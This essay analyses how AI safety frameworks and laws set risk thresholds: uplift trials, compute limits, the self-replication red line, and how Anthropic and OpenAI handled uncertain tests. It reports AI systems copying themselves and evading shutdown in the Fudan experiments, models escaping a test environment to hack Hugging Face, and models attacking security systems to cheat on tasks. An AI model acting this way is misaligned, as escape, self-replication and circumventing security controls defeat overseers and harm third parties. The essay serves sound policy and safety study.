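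The overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. Low scores were expected, because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice and this field is young. A fairer comparison is with the 54 per cent that a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion, which is three times the median.

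Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on numerical risk thresholds, typically because they relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. Frameworks typically promised protections against misuse once a model reached a threshold, but no company scored above 10 per cent for setting numerical standards that those protections must meet, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

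Commitments to halt development scored somewhat higher. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each scored 50 per cent, and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less. Even these four had large gaps. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level but didn't address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Meta's promise applied if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This has the same problem of a moving comparison, since a model that is only as dangerous as a rival's wouldn't meet the condition.

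Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company could score well with a precise threshold set far too high. The boundary between "partially" addressed (25 per cent) and "moderately" addressed (50 per cent) is vague, though they published their reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can disagree. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

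The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion about risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. It compared five companies' 2025 frameworks with the EU Code of Practice, which calls for "clear and measurable thresholds". It found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds were mostly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests. It found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

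xAI was the exception, since it had numbers. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Any two evaluators could apply these limits and get the same answer. But the Future of Life Institute points out that xAI tied them neither to a threat scenario nor to particular safeguards. It is hard to see why a model that is dishonest 49 per cent of the time should be acceptable.

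### Rewriting one threshold

The threshold "the model significantly helps a novice make a biological weapon" is too vague to measure as written. A good target, which Pistillo quotes from British government guidance, is that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model has met the threshold. Meeting this target takes seven decisions. The figures below are illustrative unless a source is named.

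In a threshold, "novice" might mean a school leaver or a chemistry graduate. The developer could specify adults with a basic university education in science and no laboratory training, criteria that a recruiter can check from a CV. Experts need a separate condition, because a model could be useless to a novice and still help a trained biologist do something much worse.

Anthropic's 2025 wording assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. A year-long trial would be too slow for a company that releases several models a year, so the test might give participants eight weeks, a fixed budget and a teaching laboratory, and set a shorter task to match. Participants should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because the threshold concerns what the model can do. Raman and colleagues also want testers to have versions they don't need to jailbreak.

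Outside specialists choose a harmless task of similar difficulty to stand in for making a weapon. They write down in advance what counts as finishing it, and the graders don't know which participants could use the model. Many uplift studies instead ask people to write a plan, which experts then rate for accuracy and completeness. This is much cheaper, but two experts can easily rate the same plan differently. They are less likely to disagree about whether laboratory work succeeded.

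A comparison group with the same background gets the same time, money and laboratory, along with the internet but no AI tools released after 2023. The developer can also run a third group with the best rival model to learn what releasing its own model would add. But the trigger condition should depend on the 2023 comparison. Otherwise, a series of small improvements over rival models could add up to a large one without ever meeting the condition.

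Raman and colleagues take a "substantial" effect to be more than a merely detectable one. One of their thresholds is an absolute increase of 25 percentage points in the chance of success, for example from 10 per cent to 35. A relative increase of 25 per cent would only raise it from 10 per cent to 12.5. For tests that compare people with experts, their threshold is half the distance from novice to expert, provided that this is at least 10 points. If novices score 20 and experts 80, a model that brings novices to 50 has reached it. They set this threshold below expert level to leave a margin of safety.

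**The confidence level.** Suppose each group has 100 people, and 10 succeed without the model and 30 with it. The measured gain is 20 points, which is below the 25-point line. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of gains reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 9 points to 31, so the true gain might well be above the line. Raman and colleagues mention that a rule could compare the line with either the average gain, in which case this model would pass, or the upper end of the interval, in which case it would not.

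The choice between these rules has a large effect on the cost. With the same success rates, the results would be:

| People in each group | Measured gain | 95% confidence interval | Does it rule out a gain of 25 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 points | 0 to 40 | No |
| 100 | 20 points | 9 to 31 | No |
| 500 | 20 points | 15 to 25 (just under) | Yes, barely |

Few developers will want to put a thousand people through eight weeks of laboratory work. But under the first rule, a company could run a tiny trial, get a lucky result and declare its model below the threshold. The second rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which seems right when other people bear the risk. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold. A tripwire should also specify what happens in the meantime, or the company could use the larger study as a reason to wait.

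A threshold should specify when the model will be tested, because results go out of date as people find better ways to use it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Testing before deployment scored 1.46 and testing at regular intervals scored 1.41. The developer could require a result before general release and a new test every six months.

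Put together, the condition might read:

> A model meets this condition unless a test rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a gain of 25 percentage points or more. The test must have been completed before the model's general release and within the past six months. The gain is the difference in success rate on the agreed stand-in task between novices who have the model and similar novices who have only the online tools of 2023. Both groups have eight weeks and the same budget and laboratory.

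This version is clumsier than the original sentence and needs an appendix to describe the task and the participants. One advantage over the original is that a company that never runs the test has met the condition.

The measurable threshold still requires plenty of judgement, since specialists may disagree about whether the stand-in task is hard enough, and somebody had to pick 25 points. But they make these judgements before anyone knows how the model did, so nobody can choose the answer that lets a particular model through. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a measure's reliability, which is whether different evaluators get consistent results, from its validity, which is whether it reflects the risk it is supposed to measure. Rewriting the threshold makes it much more reliable, but its validity depends almost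 entirely on the stand-in task.

### The case against fixed numbers

Many experts are unenthusiastic about numerical thresholds. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders scored 1.56, the highest agreement of all 98 statements. The statement that they should be quantitative, or at least expressed as ranges, scored only 0.62, and nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it. These results are compatible because outsiders can verify some conditions that contain no number, such as whether a model has copied itself to another computer without permission. The survey dates from autumn 2024 and drew heavily on a network of policy experts, so it is weak evidence of what testing specialists would say now.

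One objection is that a number can look more scientific than it is. Kasirzadeh criticised Anthropic's original 2023 policy for defining catastrophe by thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars without rigorously justifying either figure. She adds that a company could argue for a higher number to put its own system in a lower risk class. The 25-point line is open to the same criticism. Raman and colleagues note that it roughly matches an earlier Anthropic warning line, but they don't derive it from an estimate of harm. Such an estimate would need to include how many people attempt an attack, which the uplift trial doesn't measure. If four people a year attempt one, a gain of 25 points means about one extra successful attack every year, but if one person tries every 40 years, it means one every 160 years.

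A fixed test also gives developers something to train for. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and the surveyed experts agreed fairly strongly (1.20) that this is a problem for thresholds. A company with a limit on answers to restricted questions could train its model to refuse questions that resemble the test and change little else.

Another worry is that developers might commit to a test too early. A developer that chose its task and comparison group in 2023, before anyone had much experience with uplift trials, might have to keep using a poor test because changing it would look like cheating. Its staff might also spend their time on a threshold that no longer matters while a more serious danger goes unexamined.

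Anthropic has leaned towards judgement for some time. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company prefers the flexibility of "affirmative cases", arguments that a particular model is safe, to evaluations that its board has approved in advance. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy likewise asks for strong arguments and gives little advance detail about tests. This makes sense because a written argument can use the best evidence available at the time, including evidence that nobody thought of when drafting the policy. It can also address a model that passes every listed test but is dangerous in a way those tests don't cover.

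### Fixed tests that start a review

These objections are much stronger when crossing a threshold decides the outcome than when it starts a process. If crossing 25 points automatically banned a model, treating scores of 24 and 26 so differently would be hard to defend. If it requires the developer to stop and explain itself, an error of a few points causes some delay. Raman and colleagues ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds for much the same reason, given how little data there is.

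The experts surveyed seem to agree that a company should examine a model further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold, an idea that scored 1.49. They were evenly balanced on a strict decision rule, such as a ban on deployment, which scored 0.00. The Frontier Model Forum similarly thinks its members' biological threshold should mainly inform decisions about further assessments or safeguards. It also doubts that any single test could determine whether a model has crossed that threshold.

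Training to the test is harder to prevent, but the developer can publish the rule and keep the test items secret, preferably with an outside body that replaces them regularly. The policy can also give each test an expiry date, so that early mistakes can be corrected. A developer that changes its test on a date it announced two years earlier attracts less suspicion than one that changes it the week after a bad result. The developer can also run the old and new tests side by side once, so that outsiders can see whether the change shifted the threshold.

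In this scheme, case-by-case argument works well after a threshold has been crossed, but it is a poor substitute for the threshold. If a company decides which evidence matters after seeing the results, outsiders can't tell a good argument from a convenient one. Stelling and colleagues similarly distinguish frameworks that help a company learn, where flexibility is appropriate, from frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. They judge that current frameworks serve the first purpose better. That might be acceptable for an internal handbook, but companies also present these policies to the public as promises.

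A review can make the threshold vague again, though. "We will conduct further assessment" commits a company to very little if every assessment may find the risk acceptable. The tripwire therefore has to specify what happens by default. The stronger safeguards apply from the day the test result arrives, and the company can lift them only by publishing its reasons for thinking the result was misleading. If the review hasn't finished by a stated deadline, the company treats the threshold as crossed.

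## Precise conditions that track the wrong thing

A trigger condition can be reliable, in Kasirzadeh's sense, without being valid. Two evaluators may always agree on whether a model meets the condition, even if it has little to do with the danger. Similarly, a height limit on a fairground ride protects children only if the short ones are those who could slip out of the harness, however precisely the fairground measures them.

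An exact condition may stay unmet when the danger arrives, or be met when nothing dangerous has happened. Precision can even make the first kind of failure harder to challenge, because a company can show that its model is below the line. Two well-known conditions have had this kind of problem, limits on the computing power used in training and an international red line against AI systems that copy themselves.

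### The legal lines on training compute

The EU's AI Act sets the lower of the two main legal thresholds. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. The Act treats such a model as posing systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

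California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review's summary, the law calls a foundation model a frontier model if its training took "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. The law places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

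Both laws count computation beyond the first long training run. SB 53's total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to a law firm's guide, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. The total described in the preamble to the EU's Act also includes computation used for fine-tuning before release and for generating synthetic training data. If another company later modifies the model, Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat that company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original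 compute.

### Frontier models that fall below it

These rules are clear, and a developer can apply them using its own records. But many of the models that the word "frontier" suggests now fall below SB 53's threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the company has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it seems close to the total defined in SB 53.

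Anthropic may still legally be a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" does not rule out that the company's largest models, Fable and Mythos, used more. If they did, the company is covered, but duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report on release, would not apply to its models below the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

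Nesov's estimates show how little outsiders can check. He had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations in the initial training of its Opus 4 models, but he now thinks several of them used fewer than 10^26. So until the company published its figure, a careful observer was probably wrong about whether those models crossed the legal threshold.

Frontier models aren't necessarily dangerous, and a model can be risky without being at the frontier. A month after California passed the law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's latest models were under the 10^26 threshold, although American government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Carnegie also warned that more efficient training could put more capable and riskier models under the threshold.

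### How fast the line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, an ability that took *C* operations takes *C*/*g*^*t* *t* years later. If *g* is 6, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later.

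The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is probably too low for the leading companies, which have private methods and data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods also help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a design that saves a tenth of the compute at small scale makes a large run four times as efficient.

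The two rates give very different pictures of what an ability that first took 10^26 operations would need later:

| Years later | If efficiency grows sixfold a year | If it grows 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Even at the slower rate, more capable models fall below a fixed threshold each year. At the faster rate, a model as capable as one exactly at California's threshold in 2025 would fall below the EU's threshold within about 15 months.

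That is roughly the time between the signing of SB 53, in September 2025, and the start of 2027, when California's Department of Technology begins its annual reports on whether the definitions still fit. The department can only recommend a change. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators replaced this power with the reports, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the threshold without a new law.

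### Compute as a first filter

The main advantage of compute over any test of ability is that a developer knows the planned figure before it trains the model. Any other trigger condition in this field requires a model to exist already, and by then somebody may have stolen it or it may have done harm inside the company. Measuring compute also costs almost nothing, and a model can't lower the figure by hiding what it can do.

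Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sensibly argue that training compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". In their scheme, a regulator also considers test results, how independently a system acts and where people use it, then assigns the strictest tier that any of the four factors warrants. A large training run is therefore enough to bring a model under scrutiny, and the other factors can do so even when the training run is small.

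For a filter of this kind, misses matter much more than false alarms. If a developer spends enormous sums on a mediocre model, the model gets tested unnecessarily and the developer loses some time. But a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may not be tested at all. This is a reason to set the threshold low and to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

If a compute threshold falls each year, it might soon cover a great many universities and small companies. California's, falling sixfold a year, would reach 4.6 × 10^23 operations after three years, not far above the roughly 3 × 10^23 that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Legislators could exempt small developers, as SB 53 partly does with its revenue test, but this protects people only if small developers can't build dangerous models.

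Some states use spending instead. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which covers any organisation that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on any one model. Spending is also easy to count, but a spending threshold drifts too, because better methods reduce both the money and the compute needed to reach a given ability.

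Despite the drift, compute limits still have some use for the most capable models. Nesov guesses that an early version of Fable needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since have cut the requirement threefold. Matching it would still take about 10^26, so a regulator watching for runs of that size would catch a new developer's attempt. But another threefold gain would lower the figure to about 3 × 10^25.

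### Replacing compute with loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training. It falls as models improve, and it tracks ability more closely than compute does. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. This is a proper tripwire, and it would register efficiency improvements that a compute count misses.

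Pretraining loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports figures from Kaplan's reply. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. The companies measure loss on different data and ran the tests under different settings, so comparisons between their models are weaker evidence than the comparison among the Sonnet models.

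A limit based on loss may also trigger too early. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the previous four years, while measured capability had not sped up as much. Researchers disagree about why. If the capability measures are right, the limit could stop a company well before its models became much more dangerous.

Kaplan also warns that if a limit stopped developers from improving their pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might make their models harder to align. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well the model can evade monitoring and how much of the work on new AI systems it does itself. It would also let independent evaluators see inside the company. These measures track the danger more closely but are much harder to make precise. Measuring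 how much research an AI system does, for instance, requires deciding how to split the credit between an engineer who had the idea and an AI agent that did everything else.

### The red line on self-replication

Red lines are meant to specify dangerous conduct directly, unlike compute limits, which are only a proxy for danger. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban certain things outright because no amount of careful management would make them acceptable.

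The best-known attempt for AI is the March 2024 Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement, whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, set out five red lines. One was that AI systems should not be able to make copies of themselves, or improve themselves, unless they had "explicit human approval and assistance". The worry is that people could not switch off a system that had spread to many computers.

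Nine months later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two models had crossed the line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, both ordinary models that anyone could download. They connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself, and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10.

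The researchers also tried two extensions. In one, the system was to copy itself if it found that it was about to be shut down. In the other, it was to make a copy that would make further copies. Both worked in some trials, but people had specified both goals.

Whether the models crossed the line depends on how the statement is read. They had copied themselves without assistance, but a researcher had asked them to, which amounts to approval. On this reading, the experiment showed that the models followed instructions and had some skill with a command line. The Fudan team could reply that the statement concerns what a system is *able* to do, and that the request was only a way to test this. A system that can copy itself without help when told to could also do so when nobody has told it to, unless something in its training or surroundings stops it.

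Both readings are reasonable, and more trials of the same kind could not settle which is right. The phrase combines a limit on conduct with a limit on ability, and the Fudan experiment satisfied only one of them. "Approval" concerns the relationship between a system and the people in charge of it, but a test of ability has to begin with somebody asking for the behaviour.

The ability reading also covers too much, because copying files and starting a program are easy. In 1988 the Morris worm, a short program with no intelligence, spread to thousands of computers without anyone's approval. The Fudan models did not have to break into anything, since they already had access to the files they needed. A modest language model attached to a script that copies it arguably meets the condition, but it poses little threat to anyone who can unplug the computer.

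The paper called for international cooperation and attracted a good deal of press attention, but little else happened in response. Meta and Alibaba left both models available, and withdrawing them would have achieved little because people had already downloaded them. The Beijing statement set a trigger condition but did not say who would judge whether a system had crossed a red line, or what anyone should do if one had.

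### What later tests measured

Later work supported the finding and made it look less alarming. In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. When a third of the systems tested meet a condition meant to mark an intolerable danger, the condition may be in the wrong place. For the models of early 2025, that is much more likely than that the world is in serious trouble.

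*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's government-run AI Security Institute, tests the separate skills an AI model would need to replicate itself. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secured system, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups when allowed ten attempts at each task, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication yet, but were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per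 cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

The Fudan and British results don't really conflict. Fudan asked whether a model could start another copy of itself, while *RepliBench* asked whether it could do what an escaped model would need to do to survive. The British question is more relevant to the danger, and a developer could build a better condition from it, such as this one:

> A model meets this condition if, in a realistic simulation, it puts a working copy of itself on computers its operator does not control, pays for the computers, and keeps the copy running for a week while a security team tries to remove it.

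The week is arbitrary, but each clause excludes something harmless that the Beijing wording covered. A model's conduct needs a separate condition with a lower threshold. If a developer's logs show that a model has copied its weights anywhere without a named employee's recorded approval, the developer investigates at once, however clumsy the attempt. The word "approval" is clear enough here because someone can check whether the record exists.

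### Dangers that the lines missed

Even a better condition on copying would miss dangerous behavior that involves no copying. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin's account describes no copying, so a ban on self-replication would not have applied.

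Another red line in the Beijing statement forbids systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The hack was certainly autonomous, but whether the harm was serious enough is debatable. A more damaging attack by the same models might have settled the question.

California said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold either, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law precisely defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Models breaking out of a test and into another company's systems are an obvious warning of worse to come, but they can do it without hurting anyone. OpenAI has since proposed wording that is less precise than the law's threshold but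 much closer to what happened. It asked California to cover models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose its confidential information.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure the lines were operational and robustly enforced. The campaign left the choice of lines to governments but offered examples. One would prohibit systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This is nearly the same as the Beijing wording and has the same ambiguity.

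Governments look unlikely to meet the deadline, which is less than four weeks away. In November, Amodei welcomed a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. He also cites a White House accord that encourages companies to admit independent evaluators. Both could help people find out that a system had crossed a red line, but neither is an agreement on where the lines are.

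*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) announces recommendations that would let California cap recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown. It describes recursive self-improvement as a model being able to design its own successor "without human input". If legislators copy that phrase into a statute, a company could avoid the definition by having one employee approve each design, even if AI systems did all the rest of the work. A limit on the share of research that AI systems carry out would be harder to avoid this way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking that share, along with how well people oversee the AI agents doing the work.

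## When a test cannot settle whether the line is crossed

Even when a tripwire's condition is precise and tracks the right danger, an evaluation may not determine whether a model has the capability in question. A policy needs to specify what happens in that case, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both set off tripwires without knowing whether their models had crossed the line.

### A test that can only rule a capability out

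McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores on a test, if any, would rule a capability in or out. Their example is a multiple-choice test of how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. An imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. Undergraduates in science and engineering score 60 per cent, and a model that can't match them is unlikely to be much help with real laboratory work.

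This test can rule out the capability but cannot confirm it. If the score is 60 per cent or higher, even 100 per cent, the developer concludes only that there is some evidence of the capability and that it must test further.

Even the rule-out score is less reliable than it looks. The imaginary developer admits that about 30 per cent of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most attackers wouldn't need. If each question has four options and a model guesses on that 30 per cent, it could answer almost three quarters of the relevant questions correctly and still score below 60 per cent overall. The developer would do better to apply the cut-off to the relevant questions alone.

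### How the default changes the outcome

A developer can promise to act if tests prove that a model has a capability, or to act unless tests rule it out. These promises differ only when the tests are inconclusive, in which case only the second requires the developer to act.

Suppose a developer tests 100 models, of which 30 have a dangerous capability, with these invented results:

| Test result | Models with the capability | Models without it |
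|---|---|---|
| Ruled in | 5 | 0 |
| Undetermined | 23 | 20 |
| Ruled out | 2 | 50 |

If the developer acts only when tests prove the capability is present, it responds to 5 of the 30 dangerous models (17 per cent) and burdens none of the 70 harmless ones. If it acts unless the tests rule the capability out, it responds to 28 of the dangerous models (93 per cent) but also burdens 20 of the harmless ones. The models and tests are the same in both cases, so in this example changing the default increases the response to dangerous models more than most improvements to the tests could.

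A tripwire that required proof and relied on a test like the one McCaslin and colleagues describe could never go off, whatever the model scored.

A promise to "test further" amounts to waiting for proof if the developer carries on as before in the meantime.

### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company did not know whether the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests than the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reported that it therefore "could not rule out the need" for its ASL-3 Standard, a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model.

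The new protections included classifiers, which are small AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found jailbreaks, and used more than 100 security controls to guard the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, and the company would have a better chance of noticing.

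Anthropic summarised its policy at the time as requiring the higher standard if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under that wording, the doubt about Opus 4 was enough to make the protections compulsory. Yet Anthropic presented them as a precaution, and pointed out that the policy allowed it to apply more protection than it was sure a model needed. The difference matters to outsiders because a company can drop a voluntary precaution whenever it likes.

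Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The doubt has since persisted through a series of more capable models, and the protections have become routine.

### Astra from first warning to release

OpenAI had also begun planning for this uncertainty before it had to. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published in December 2025, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. Its models' scores on one kind of hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in three months. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

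The Critical level is much more demanding. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and develops working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

Safeguards at this level are required even during development, so OpenAI tightened its rules for work on Astra in August, as soon as it could no longer rule the level out.

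*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended automated monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

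The tripwire was not the only cause of the slowdown. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, but that pause followed the Hugging Face hack in July. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. OpenAI cited both the hack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for its caution, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the Critical threshold caused.

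On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored perfectly on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but this was weak evidence because its training data might have contained some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

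This evidence doesn't prove the first condition, which requires success against "many" systems. OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence, and its conclusion seems sensible. But a company that wanted to avoid the label could have pointed to the word "many" and asked for another month of tests. OpenAI had less reason to do so because it had already accepted many of the label's burdens on 7 August. If it had waited for proof, the stricter safeguards would have been due 25 days later, after much of the work they were meant to protect was done.

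OpenAI released Astra, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

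Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI first said that the model might have reached the highest level in the framework. Whether that was too soon depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but the outer layers of filtering and monitoring still had to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that the model did not refuse.

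OpenAI also worried that a capable model might misbehave without any malicious user. It tested models on very hard or impossible tasks where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about how Astra behaves, but it has no bearing on whether Astra reached the Critical level, which concerns what the model can do.

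### Two thresholds with different defaults

In June 2026, Anthropic judged one model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and resolved its doubts in opposite directions. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 could do this. It still treated the model as having reached CB-1, which it said it would do "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

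The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

The most striking evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops against an engineered disease. Six biologists, three plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. In 16 hours, the teams produced plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

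Six teams are too few to settle much. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. But even equal performance would be worrying, because it would suggest that the model had made up for what the generalists didn't know. Since every team used the model, the exercise can't show how large the gap between generalists and specialists would have been without it.

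Other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 had not crossed the line. It rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans even though it had noticed flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan catastrophic biological attacks, and reviewers found critical gaps in all five plans. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

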